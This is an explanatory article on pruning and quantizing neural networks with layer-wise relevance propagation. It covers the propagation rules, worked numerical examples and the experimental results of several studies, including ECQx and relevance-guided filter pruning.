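# Pruning and compressing neural networks with layer-wise relevance propagation

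## Background: relevance scores, pruning and quantization

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining the output of a neural network. It takes the score that the network computed for one input, such as the score for "cat" on a photograph, and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. The share each part receives is called its relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) to show which pixels of an image had contributed to a classification. The backward pass also gives a score to every neuron between the output and the pixels, and researchers have since used these scores to decide which parts of a network to delete and which weights to store at lower precision.

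Much of this work comes from one group of researchers in Berlin. Klaus-Robert Müller, head of the Machine Learning Group at the Technical University (TU Berlin), and Wojciech Samek, head of the AI department at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), led the team that developed LRP, according to Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*. The Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), which grew out of a 2019 merger of two AI centres and is based at TU Berlin, links the two institutions. Müller co-directs it, and Samek, who is also a professor at TU Berlin, is a fellow. Samek also co-wrote the group's papers on pruning and quantization, so people who helped invent LRP ran many of the tests of whether it works for compression.

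### What pruning and quantization are for

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives from the previous layer (their activations) by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. In many networks that function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, often millions of them. *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer et al., 2019) reports that VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, has about 138 million parameters, takes up more than 500 megabytes and needs 15.5 billion arithmetic operations to classify one image. Extra weights help during training, but many may be unnecessary afterwards, especially if a user needs only two of a network's ten possible outputs.

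Pruning means removing parts of a trained network or setting them to zero. Quantization keeps the parts but stores their weights with fewer bits by allowing only a few distinct values. With n permitted values, each weight needs log₂ n bits, so 16 values need 4 bits instead of the usual 32. At 4 bits, the weights of VGG-16 would shrink from roughly 550 megabytes to 70. Quantization introduces rounding error, and Becking, Dreyer and colleagues (2021) note in *ECQx* that networks with fewer than 8 bits per weight often need retraining to compensate. They also point out that setting weights to zero is a form of quantization in which zero is the only value those weights can take. Their method extends entropy-constrained quantization and is designed to produce weights that need few bits and are often zero.

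Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, regardless of their position. The share of zeros is the network's sparsity. A sparse network compresses into a small file, but its weight tables keep their shape, so it runs faster only with software or hardware that can skip the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads (the parallel units a transformer uses to relate the pieces of its input to one another), or filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image to detect the same pattern at every position. Removing whole units makes the layer itself smaller, so it runs faster on ordinary hardware. Convolutional layers usually account for most of the running time and fully connected layers for most of the memory, so Yeom and colleagues recommend concentrating on convolutional layers to save computation and on fully connected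 layers to save space.

Most studies follow much the same procedure. They score every part of the network with a pruning criterion, remove the lowest-scoring parts, and repeat until the network reaches a target size or loses too much accuracy. The pruning rate is the share of candidate parts removed so far. Between rounds, the network may be fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the task at hand. Fine-tuning can repair a poor choice because the remaining weights adjust to compensate for the missing part. Without it, every mistake stays in the network, so Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, call identifying removable structures the key challenge in pruning without retraining. Retraining is often impractical, for example when a hospital has too few scans to train on or a phone has too little power.

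### The older criteria

The simplest pruning criterion is weight magnitude, with the smallest weights removed first. A whole filter's score combines the magnitudes of its weights into a single number. This criterion needs no data and almost no computation, but it ignores how the network uses each weight, so it rates a large weight as important even if it is attached to a neuron that never fires.

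The gradient criterion measures how steeply the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, changes when a part's value changes slightly. Parts with small gradients are pruned first. But gradients measure sensitivity, and the output may be very sensitive to a part that currently contributes nothing to it. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) makes this objection when comparing gradients with LRP for finding the words that decide a document's topic.

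The first-order Taylor criterion multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. For activation a and loss L, setting a to zero changes L by about −a · ∂L/∂a, so the size of the product estimates how much damage deleting the neuron would do. Older methods such as optimal brain damage used second-order terms, which describe how the gradient itself changes, but these require more computation.

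### How LRP assigns relevance

LRP needs one forward pass and one backward pass. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) describes the general procedure. In the forward pass, the network processes an input x and the program records every activation. The backward pass starts at the output neuron for the class in question, whose relevance is its score f(x) before conversion to a probability.

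Next, each neuron j hands its relevance R_j down to the neurons that fed it. Neuron i, with activation a_i and connecting weight w_ij, contributed z_ij = a_i · w_ij to the sum z_j = Σ_i z_ij. Its share of the relevance is its share of that sum:

R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

A neuron usually feeds several neurons in the layer above and receives a message from each, so its own relevance is the total:

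R_i = Σ_j R(i←j)

LRP repeats this step layer by layer until the relevance reaches the input. A ReLU passes relevance through unchanged. A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest of several activations, passes all the relevance to the neuron with that activation.

The shares z_ij / z_j add up to 1, so the total relevance in each layer equals the starting value. Becking and colleagues compare this conservation property to Kirchhoff's laws, under which the current that enters a junction must also leave it. Most neurons add a constant, the bias, to their sum. For conservation to hold exactly, the bias has to count as one more input with its own share, which is not passed to lower layers.

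The basic formula has a weakness where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 100 and −99 leave a sum of 1, and the two neurons receive 100 and −99 times the relevance that came in. Where the sum is exactly zero the formula breaks down altogether. The epsilon rule (LRP-ε) keeps both signs and adds a small constant, with the sign of z_j, to the denominator:

R(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

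Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use a constant of one millionth, which changes little except where z_j is very close to zero. The positive-only rule (LRP-α1β0) instead drops every contribution that lowered the neuron's value. With z⁺ for a contribution that is positive, and zero otherwise:

R(i←j) = (z⁺_ij / Σ_i z⁺_ij) · R_j

The z⁺ rule belongs to a family of rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately and weight them by α and β. Its shares all lie between 0 and 1, so relevance scores cannot grow without bound, but a neuron that strongly reduces the output gets the same score as one that contributes nothing.

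The choice of propagation rule noticeably affects the results. Binder and colleagues replaced pixels with random noise, most relevant first, in 5,000 images from each of two collections, and measured how quickly the class score fell. Of five settings, the epsilon rule with ε = 1 ranked the pixels best by this measure, and the positive-only rule ranked them worst. A rule that ranks pixels badly may still rank filters well, however. Yeom and colleagues chose the positive-only rule for pruning, partly because its scores change less abruptly from one input to the next.

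Pruning needs one number per removable part, for the task as a whole. A filter produces a neuron at every position in the image, so its relevance is the sum over all those positions. For an attention head the sum runs over all the pairs of input pieces that the head compares. One then averages over a set of n reference samples, the inputs chosen to represent the task:

mean R = (1/n) · Σ R(x), summed over the reference samples x

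The choice of reference samples affects which parts of the network pruning keeps. If the samples all show dogs, it keeps the parts that matter for recognising dogs. Researchers can use the same approach to look for a circuit, a small part of a network that is enough for one behaviour. Yeom's group also changed the starting value from f(x) to 1 for every sample, so that images on which the network is very confident do not dominate the average.

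### A worked example

In this example, four neurons, A to D, contribute 6, −4, 2 and 0 to a single output with no bias. The output is therefore 6 − 4 + 2 + 0 = 4, and it is assigned a starting relevance of 1.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Relevance, basic rule | Relevance, positive-only rule | Change in output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −6 |
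| B | 4 | −1 | −4 | −1 | 0 | +4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pruning by weight magnitude removes the neurons in the order B, C, A, D. Deleting B first doubles the output from 4 to 8, while D is removed last even though deleting it would not change the output on this input. Signed relevance, lowest first, gives B, D, C, A, so it also starts by deleting B. Absolute relevance gives D, C, B, A, which matches the order of the actual output changes from smallest to largest. The positive-only rule gives B and D the same score, although deleting B changes the output by 4 and deleting D does not change it.

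Whether to prune B early depends on the purpose of pruning. Removing it raises the "dog" score, but a neuron that lowers that score may be what stops the network from classifying a cat as a dog. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues treat the choice between signed and absolute relevance as a setting to tune by experiment.

In the table, each neuron's relevance under the basic rule, multiplied by −4, exactly equals the change in output when that neuron is deleted. This holds for a single linear layer but not for a deep network. Even adding a ReLU after the output breaks the match. Deleting A takes the sum to −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output falls by 4 instead of the 6 implied by the relevance, and A matters no more than B. In a deep network, every deletion alters the inputs of all later layers and switches some of their ReLUs on or off, whereas the relevance scores describe the network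 before the deletion. Deletions also interact, even in the linear case. Removing B and C together changes the output by only +2 because their effects partly cancel, which no ranking of single neurons can show.

### The link to activation times gradient

Each contribution in the table is a neuron's activation times its weight. In a single linear layer, that weight is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, so basic-rule relevance is activation times gradient, divided here by 4. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, showed that the identity also holds in deep ReLU networks if the denominators include the biases and ε is negligible.

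The proof works down from the output. Write f for the output score and c for the starting relevance divided by f. The claim is that every neuron has

R_i = c · a_i · ∂f/∂a_i

At the output this is true by definition, since the relevance there is c · f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. Suppose it is true for all neurons j in one layer. Then, for a neuron i in the layer below,

R_i = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · c · a_j · ∂f/∂a_j

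If neuron j is active, the ReLU passes its sum through unchanged, so a_j = z_j and the two cancel. If it is inactive, a_j is zero and the term vanishes, just as no gradient flows through an inactive ReLU. This leaves c · a_i times the sum of w_ij · ∂f/∂a_j over the active neurons. By the chain rule, that sum is ∂f/∂a_i.

The factor c is the same for every neuron on a given sample. It equals 1 when the starting value is f(x) and 1/f(x) when the starting value is 1. If f(x) is positive, c does not change the ranking of neurons within a sample, but it affects how much each sample counts in an average over many samples.

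The basic rule thus comes close to the older Taylor criterion. The main difference is that the Taylor criterion uses the gradient of the loss, while LRP uses the gradient of the output score. With the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient shrinks towards zero on samples that the network classifies correctly and with confidence, so those samples hardly affect a Taylor score. LRP with a starting value of 1 distributes the same total relevance for each of them. The epsilon rule with a tiny constant is also nearly identical to activation times gradient. The positive-only rule is not, because its denominators leave out the negative contributions and no longer cancel against the activations.

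The identity does not hold for activation functions other than the ReLU. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the epsilon rule still follows the chain rule for these functions, but replaces the activation function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. Transformers differ further from the ReLU case because their attention heads contain a softmax, which turns a set of scores into proportions, and LRP needs additional rules to pass relevance through it.

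## Removing filters and attention heads from image classifiers

Yeom and colleagues tested relevance as a pruning criterion for image classifiers in a 2019 preprint, published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2021. Their procedure runs the reference samples through the network, computes every filter's relevance with the positive-only rule, and deletes the 5% of filters with the lowest scores, along with their connections. It then repeats these steps on the smaller network, deleting another 5% each time. Fine-tuning after each deletion is optional. Recomputing relevance takes extra passes through the network, but it lets the ranking reflect earlier deletions.

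The method ranks filters from all layers together, so their scores must be comparable across layers. Gradients often aren't, because their typical size varies from layer to layer. The paper therefore corrects the other criteria it tests (weight magnitude, gradient and Taylor) by dividing each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer. Yeom and colleagues argue that relevance needs no such correction because LRP conserves its total from layer to layer. If the total is 1, a filter with a score of 0.02 carries 2% of the relevance, whichever layer it is in.

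Conservation also makes a filter's score depend on the width of its layer. The average filter receives about 1.6% of the layer's relevance in a layer of 64 filters, but only 0.2% in a layer of 512, so a single ranking across all layers tends to delete from wide layers first. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues find high relevance in the first layers of one network and attribute it to the small number of filters there. Deleting from wide layers first may be desirable, since a filter in a narrow layer has fewer possible substitutes.

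Yeom and colleagues first tested the method on toy problems, in which small networks classify points in a plane. They removed 1,000 of the 3,000 hidden neurons and repeated each setting 50 times. Choosing neurons by relevance worked better than choosing them by weight magnitude when there were five or more reference samples per class.

### Results with and without fine-tuning

The larger tests used networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. In one test, the networks sorted the Scene 15 photographs into 15 kinds of indoor and outdoor scene, with fine-tuning during pruning. After 55% of the filters were removed, ResNet-50, which has shortcut connections that let activations skip layers, had 85.4% accuracy when pruned by relevance and 78.7 to 80.3% when pruned by the other criteria. The difference was much smaller for VGG-16, which had 84.0%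 accuracy with relevance and 82.1 to 83.0% with the other criteria.

The VGG-16 pruned by relevance also needed more computation per image than the versions pruned by the Taylor or gradient criterion, although all had lost the same number of filters. Filters in early layers perform more operations because they slide across a larger image. In VGG-16 the early layers are also the narrow ones, which conservation tends to protect, and this probably explains why relevance pruning reduced computation less. A user who cares about speed would have to compare the criteria at equal computation, where a lead of one or two points might disappear.

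Relevance had a clearer advantage without fine-tuning, where the other criteria performed much worse. In these experiments, Yeom and colleagues used only ten images per class and pruned the ImageNet networks for a narrower task, either telling three ImageNet classes apart or telling cats from dogs. For the cat and dog task, they removed more than 99% of the convolutional filters and presented the result as a usable classifier.

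### The claim to be first

Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky linked pruning with explanation in *Skeletonization* (1988), so Yeom and colleagues' conclusion is too broad when it describes their work as the first link between the two areas of research. Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's "relevance" as the increase in error when the unit is missing, estimated it with a derivative, and trimmed the least relevant units. One of their stated aims was to make the network's behaviour easier to understand.

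LRP had also appeared in an earlier pruning paper, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), published about seven months before the Berlin preprint. Elena Voita and colleagues used it to measure how much each attention head in a translation model contributed, and found that a few specialised heads contributed most. They then pruned the rest using gates that the model learned to close during further training, so LRP served only for the analysis. A third precursor, which Yeom and colleagues discuss, is NISP (2018), which passes importance scores backwards from a late layer and prunes by them, though without LRP's rules. The Berlin group can fairly claim a narrower novelty, which is using LRP's scores directly to decide what to delete and comparing them with the standard criteria.

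### A retest with tuned rules

The 2021 paper used one propagation rule throughout. In 2024, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the earlier paper, asked whether other rules would prune better. They divided each network into four groups of layers, each of which could have its own rule: the first quarter of the hidden layers, the middle hidden layers, the last quarter, and the final classification layers. Another setting determined whether pruning began with the components whose relevance was most negative or with those whose relevance was near zero.

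To compare settings, they averaged accuracy over 20 pruning rates from 0 to 95%, which corresponds to the area under the curve of accuracy against pruning rate. They narrowed down the combinations of settings with an automated search, then tested all that remained. The main comparison used three ImageNet classes, ten reference images per class and 20 random repetitions, with no fine-tuning. For this comparison, they computed relevance only once, before the first deletion, unlike in the 2021 procedure.

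The networks included a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another through 144 attention heads. The table gives the highest pruning rate at which each network kept 95% of its original accuracy, plus or minus about 3 points. Integrated gradients, another explanation method, averages gradients over a series of inputs between a baseline and the image.

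| Network and parts removed | Tuned rules | Positive-only rule (2021) | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 26% | 21% | 7% | 6% |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization, filters | 28% | 17% | 16% | 5% |
| ResNet-18, filters | 41% | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| ResNet-50, filters | 45% | 27% | 15% | 5% |
| ViT-B-16, neurons in linear layers | 57% | 48% | 33% | 26% |
| ViT-B-16, attention heads | 66% | 44% | 39% | 47% |

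The search tuned the rules on the same kind of score that the paper then uses to compare the methods, which gave the tuned rules some advantage. This advantage probably explains little of the difference on the convolutional networks, because the winning settings were so simple. For three of the four networks, the best setting used the epsilon rule in every layer and removed the parts with relevance closest to zero first. ResNet-18 differed only in its classification layers. On VGG-16, changing the order of removal affected the score more than changing the rule in any one group of layers. The 2021 rule may therefore be weak partly because it ignores negative contributions.

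On attention heads, the 2021 rule did slightly worse than random removal (44% against 47%), though the gap is within the margin of error. Random removal does well here because the transformer can lose nearly half its heads, whichever they are, and still tell three classes apart. The epsilon rule alone reached 64%, almost as much as the tuned combination. In the linear layers it reached only 49%, about the same as the 2021 rule, so tuning helped more there. An appendix swaps the two tuned figures for the transformer, giving 57% for heads and 66% for linear layers, but tuning beat the 2021 rule on both in either version.

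These rates apply to a network that has to recognise only three classes. When ResNet-18 and VGG-16 still had to distinguish all 1,000, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues could remove only a few percent of the filters before accuracy fell noticeably. The transformer tolerated about 20%. They suggest that it can lose more because its linear layers contain about 46,000 neurons, roughly ten times the number of filters in the smaller convolutional networks. Relevance pruning without retraining is mainly useful for cutting a general network down to a specialised one, and can remove much less from a network that still has to recognise all its classes.

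### Heatmaps of pruned networks

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues also examined what the transformer relied on as they removed attention heads. They pruned it to recognise corgis and compared the heatmaps of relevant pixels before and after. In their example photograph of a corgi next to a cat, pruning with tuned rules made the relevance on the cat fade before the relevance on the corgi. Random pruning disturbed the relevance on the corgi's mouth and ears much earlier, and the 2021 rule did even worse.

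Across the validation images, the change in the heatmaps had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss of confidence in the prediction. This supports the idea that the tuned rules keep the parts that matter for the task. It also means that the heatmaps added little to a simple check of the model's confidence.

Pruning and heatmaps worked best with different rules. A combination of rules that the same researchers had earlier designed with a colleague to explain vision transformers allowed only 51% of the heads to be removed, compared with 64% for the plain epsilon rule. The combination that pruned best gave noisier heatmaps and did worse in a test on about 1,000 images that perturbed pixels in order of relevance. The conflict was milder on convolutional networks, where a combination known for faithful heatmaps came within a few points of the tuned rules on every network.

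### Why does the epsilon rule work when Taylor did not?

The epsilon rule and the Taylor criterion are both close to activation times gradient, yet Taylor did badly in the 2021 tests without fine-tuning.

Unlike LRP, the Taylor criterion uses the gradient of the loss, so images that the network classifies confidently have little effect. With only ten images per class, a few uncertain ones may determine the whole ranking.

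The correction for layer size may matter too, because Taylor and LRP would spread their deletions differently across layers even if they ranked the filters within each layer identically. In the 2021 comparison, Taylor scores were divided by the square root of the sum of squared scores in their layer. If all n filters in a layer have equal scores, each then gets 1/√n, whereas conserved relevance would give each 1/n. A filter in a layer of 64 would thus score 2.8 times as much as one in a layer of 512 under Taylor, but eight times as much under LRP.

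Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues offer another reason for the epsilon rule's success. The rule's scores are noisy at the pixel level, but the researchers expect less noise in the middle of the network, and summing the scores over all positions of a filter should cancel some of the rest. This is plausible, but it would help Taylor just as much. They did not include Taylor in the retest, and they left out weight magnitude because the 2021 paper's method had already outperformed it. A direct comparison of the epsilon rule with Taylor, on the same images and with the same treatment of layers, would settle the matter.

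### The missing 99%

The two Berlin papers also seem to disagree about how much one can remove. The 2021 paper removed more than 99% of filters on a cats-versus-dogs task, while in the retest the same rule could remove only 17 to 27% on convolutional networks. Part of the gap arises because the retest sets the limit where accuracy drops below 95% of the original, and a network may remain fairly accurate well past that point.

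The number of filters that can be removed also depends on the task. Cats and dogs are broad categories, and ImageNet networks have learned many breeds of dog and several kinds of cat, so many filters could support the distinction. Three classes drawn at random may need more specific features. Results in the supplement to the 2021 paper are consistent with this, since networks that handled combined datasets had fewer dispensable filters than those that only separated cats from dogs.

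Repeated scoring is a third possible explanation, which Yasui, Matsuki and Sato of Japan's National Defense Academy have tested. Their 2025 paper, *Dynamic LRP-Based Pruning for CNNs in Data-Scarce Transfer Learning*, compared the repeated procedure of 2021 with the one-time ranking of 2024. It used the same four convolutional networks, two random ImageNet classes and 30 reference images per class, and averaged the results over five trials. The 2026 journal version, *An accuracy-aware extension to lrp-based pruning for CNNs*, added weight magnitude to the comparison. The table gives the average accuracy over pruning rates from 0 to 95%. Its last column shows the group's own method, which checks accuracy after each deletion.

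| Network | Weight magnitude | Relevance, scored once | Relevance, scored repeatedly | Repeated scoring with accuracy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.429 | 0.719 | 0.749 | 0.864 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 0.394 | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.839 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.439 | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.362 | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.870 |

Recomputing relevance helped slightly on the two VGG networks and hurt slightly on the two ResNets. If it had kept accuracy nearly intact up to 95%, its scores would have been at least as high as those in the last column, so it does not explain the 99%. The choice of cats and dogs is a more likely reason, although nobody has run the 2024 procedure on that task. The main text of the Japanese article does not specify which propagation rule the two older methods used, so the table compares deletion schedules more reliably than rules.

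### When one class collapses

Recomputing relevance can make pruning worse, which is odd because the new scores describe the current network. Yasui and colleagues found a reason when they tracked the accuracy of each class separately. Once the accuracy of one class began to slip, it often fell rapidly, until the network assigned every image to the other class. Average accuracy partly hides this, because a two-class network that always gives the same answer is still right half the time.

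They explain the collapse as a feedback loop. When pruning damages one class, its output neuron receives less signal, so less relevance flows back from it. The filters that support the class then rank lower, and the next round removes more of them, which weakens the class further. This explanation fits a backward pass that starts from the class score. In the 2021 procedure the starting value was 1 for every image, so a damaged class would pass back as much relevance as an intact one. The Japanese group describes the starting value only as a number assigned to the target class, and it is unclear whether the original normalisation would have prevented some of the collapses.

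Their remedy, DPX-SD, leaves the relevance scores alone and controls the deletions. After each step it computes the harmonic mean of the class accuracies on the reference images:

A = |C| / Σ_c (1/A_c)

Here |C| is the number of classes and A_c is the accuracy on class c. For a given average accuracy, the harmonic mean is lower when the classes are unequal. Two classes at 90% give 0.90, while one at 100% and one at 80% give 0.89. If accuracy on either class falls to zero, so does A. When a deletion lowers A, the method undoes it and tries again with half as many filters. If removing only the lowest-ranked filter still lowers A, the method protects that filter and tries the next one. After ten failed attempts, it accepts the deletion that lowered A the least.

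On VGG-16, this raised the weaker class's accuracy, averaged over all pruning rates, from 0.493 with repeated scoring alone to 0.792 in one trial, and from 0.395 to 0.826 in another. The change in deletion order was important. Yasui and colleagues conclude that a few filters with low relevance are necessary, and that ranking by relevance alone will eventually delete them. The method also did best on chest X-rays, where VGG-16 had to distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs. It takes one to three hours, depending on the number of reference images, while the older procedures take minutes.

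The least favorable result for relevance pruning comes from a control experiment in the journal version. Yasui and colleagues added the same accuracy checks to pruning by weight magnitude, which raised its score on VGG-16 from 0.429 to 0.812, higher than either form of relevance pruning without the checks. Relevance pruning with the checks still scored higher, at 0.864, but its lead over weight magnitude shrank from 0.32 to 0.05. When there is time to test each deletion, most of the benefit comes from the testing, and the choice of criterion matters much less.

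## Storing weights in fewer bits

Pruning can only keep or remove a part of the network, while quantization can choose among several values for each weight, usually including zero. Encouraged by the results of pruning filters with relevance, Becking and colleagues used relevance to adjust this choice in ECQx (preprint 2021, book chapter 2022). Sabih, Hannig and Teich had already guided quantization with another explanation method, DeepLIFT, in *Utilizing Explainable AI for Quantization and Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), but they scored whole channels of a convolutional layer, whereas ECQx scores each weight separately.

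### Entropy-constrained quantization

The simplest way to quantize a weight is to round it to the nearest permitted value. Entropy-constrained quantization (ECQ), the method that ECQx extends, also considers how much space the result will take up in a file. Common values can have short codes and rare ones need longer codes. In theory, a value shared by a fraction P of the weights needs −log₂ P bits, which is 1 bit if half the weights have it and 4.3 bits if one in twenty does. ECQ gives a weight w the permitted value c with the lowest cost:

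cost(c) = (w − c)² − λ · log₂ P_c

Here P_c is the share of the layer's weights that lie closest to c, and λ is the penalty per bit. If λ is zero, ECQ rounds each weight to the nearest value. Trained weights usually cluster around zero, so zero tends to have the largest share and the shortest code, and a higher λ assigns more weights to zero.

Suppose a weight of 0.12 can become 0, which has 80% of the weights, or 0.2, which has 5%, and λ is 0.003.

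| | Set to 0 | Set to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.0144 | 0.0064 |
| Entropy term | 0.0010 | 0.0130 |
| ECQ cost | 0.0154 | 0.0194 |
| Cost with a relevance factor of 1.5 on zero | 0.0230 | 0.0194 |

Rounding would give 0.2, but ECQ gives 0 because the entropy term moves the boundary between the two values from 0.10 to 0.13. The last row shows how ECQx can change the result back to 0.2 if the weight is relevant.

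### How relevance changes the cost of zero

In a fully connected layer, the weight between neurons i and j carries one relevance message, so its relevance is that message, R(i←j). A convolutional layer applies the same weight at many positions k, and the method adds up the messages:

R_w = Σ_k R_k(i←j)

Becking and colleagues used the epsilon rule for fully connected layers. For convolutional layers they chose a rule that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones. They avoided the positive-only rule because it ignores negative contributions, and quantization has to make a decision about every weight. After each batch of training data, they take absolute values and rescale the relevances to lie between 0 and 1. ECQx then multiplies the whole cost of zero by a factor that depends on relevance:

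cost(0) = ρ · R_w^β · (w² − λ · log₂ P_0)

The costs of the other values stay the same. The scaling factor ρ also depends on earlier batches. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, starts at the value that gives a weight of average relevance a factor of 1, which leaves that weight's assignment unchanged. Weights become harder to set to zero if their relevance is above average and easier if it is below.

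For example, if ρ is 2 and the average relevance is 0.25, β starts at 0.5. A weight with relevance 0.56 then gets the factor of 1.5 in the table, and ECQx sets it to 0.2. A weight of 0.16 with relevance 0.04 gets a factor of 0.4, which reduces the cost of setting it to zero from 0.0266 to 0.0106. This is less than the cost of setting it to 0.2, which is 0.0146, so ECQx removes a weight that ECQ would have kept.

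Another setting, the target sparsity p, limits how many extra zeros relevance can add to a layer. If p is 0.05 and relevance raises the share of zeros by more than 5 percentage points, the method lowers β. This brings all the factors closer to ρ, so fewer weights go to zero. With β at 0.25, the second weight's factor would rise from 0.4 to 0.89, and the weight would stay at 0.2.

Relevance can keep only some small weights from being set to zero, because no factor can exceed ρ. In this example, even a weight with the maximum relevance of 1 goes to zero if it is below about 0.10, as it would under plain rounding. Relevance can undo the entropy term's push towards zero, but keeping much smaller weights would require a larger ρ.

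### The training loop

ECQx trains the network while quantizing it and keeps a full-precision copy of the weights throughout. A single training step is usually too small to move a weight from one permitted value to another, and the copy lets these small changes accumulate. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The quantized network processes a batch, and the program computes the gradients and the relevance of each weight.
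2. The program scales the gradients and uses them to update the full-precision copy.
3. It assigns each weight in the copy to its nearest permitted value, which gives the shares P.
4. It computes the costs, with the relevance factor on zero, and assigns each weight to the cheapest value. The result is the quantized network for the next batch.

A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if its copy grows or its relevance rises. Becking and colleagues suggest that zeroing and restoring weights also helps the network generalise, much as dropout does by switching off random neurons during training. They repeat the training with different values of λ and p and choose among the resulting networks.

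### Results on speech and images

The experiments used three networks: a fully connected network with five hidden layers that recognised spoken words in Google Speech Commands, a VGG-16 that sorted the small CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, and a ResNet-18 that recognised 20 kinds of object in Pascal VOC photographs. Each trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) with every layer quantized, including the first and last, which many methods leave at full precision. Activations used 16 bits. In the table, "change" is the difference in accuracy from the unquantized network, in percentage points.

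| Network and bits per weight | Change, ECQx | Zeros | File reduction | Change, ECQ | Zeros | File reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 4 bits, most accurate | +1.55 | 41% | 13× | +1.37 | 30% | 13× |
| VGG-16, 4 bits, smallest file | −0.10 | 95% | 103× | −1.23 | 94% | 102× |
| VGG-16, 2 bits | −0.30 | 83% | 43× | −0.53 | 82% | 40× |
| Speech network, 4 bits, most accurate | +0.71 | 65% | 20× | +0.47 | 60% | 18× |
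| Speech network, 4 bits, smallest file | −0.34 | 80% | 29× | −1.40 | 80% | 37× |
| Speech network, 2 bits | −0.78 | 84% | 37× | −0.52 | 78% | 33× |
| ResNet-18, 4 bits, smallest file | −0.92 | 75% | 23× | −1.66 | 75% | 24× |

Relevance helps most in very sparse networks, where it preserves about one more percentage point of accuracy at the same share of zero weights. In other networks the differences are a few tenths of a point, and some may be due to chance because there is only one figure per setting.

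Networks with the same share of zeros can have different file sizes. The sparse speech network was 26% larger with relevance (ECQx) than without it (ECQ), probably because ECQ reaches 80% zeros with a higher λ, which also concentrates the remaining weights on common values. ECQx gets some of its zeros from low relevance, which does not make the other weights easier to code.

Computing relevance also slows training. An epoch with ECQx took 1.2 times as long as with ECQ for the speech network, 2.4 times for VGG-16 and 3.2 times for ResNet-18. Both methods trained for 20 epochs, so ECQ might have closed some of the gap if it had been given as much computation as ECQx. Becking and colleagues regard these slowdowns as an upper bound, since the program could compute relevance less often or reuse results from the training pass.

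### Where the 103-fold reduction comes from

The headline figure is for the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16, quantized to 4 bits with 94.67% of its weights at zero. This version has much smaller final layers than the ImageNet network and starts at about 60 megabytes, compared with 550 for the ImageNet network. Going from 32 bits to 4 reduces it eightfold, to 7.5 megabytes. The entropy coder DeepCABAC then shrinks the file to 584 kilobytes, a further factor of almost 13.

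*DeepCABAC* (Wiedemann, Kirchhoffer and colleagues, 2019) adapts this coder from the H.264 video standard. The coder turns each weight into a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the weight is zero, and updates its estimate of how likely each answer is as it goes. Arithmetic coding then combines the answers into one long number, in which a predictable answer takes a fraction of a bit. The decoder updates its estimates in the same way, so the file needs no table of probabilities.

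An ordinary Huffman code uses at least one bit per weight, which is wasteful when most weights are zero. On a sparse VGG-16 of the same size, Huffman coding used 1.33 bits per weight, the general-purpose program bzip2 used 0.71, and DeepCABAC's coder used 0.61. The network in the ECQx experiment needed about 0.3 bits per weight.

Relevance barely increased the compression, from 102-fold with ECQ alone to 103-fold, but it kept accuracy 1.1 points higher at that size. Using fewer bits per weight did not always make the file smaller. The 2-bit VGG-16 file was larger than the sparsest 4-bit one because fewer of its weights were zero.

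DeepCABAC is part of ISO/IEC 15938-17, an international standard for neural network coding published in 2022. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *NNC Technology Overview*, the standard can compress networks to less than 5% of their original size without loss of accuracy. The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Compression of neural networks for multimedia content description and analysis* (2024), adds tools for sending updates to a network, such as when many devices train one jointly. Becking, Haase and colleagues presented the first open-source implementation of the standard in *NNCodec*. The standard does not require ECQx and can code weights from other quantization methods.

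A smaller file takes less time to send and less space to store, but it does not make the network run faster. A device has to decode the file before using the weights, which then take up 4 bits each again, or more if the hardware has no 4-bit format. The zeros save time only if the device can skip them. Becking and colleagues cite a graphics card that performs 4-bit integer operations twice as fast as 8-bit ones, but those operations need both weights and activations in 4 bits, and their networks used 16-bit activations. They did not report running times for the compressed networks.

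### Choosing how many bits each layer gets

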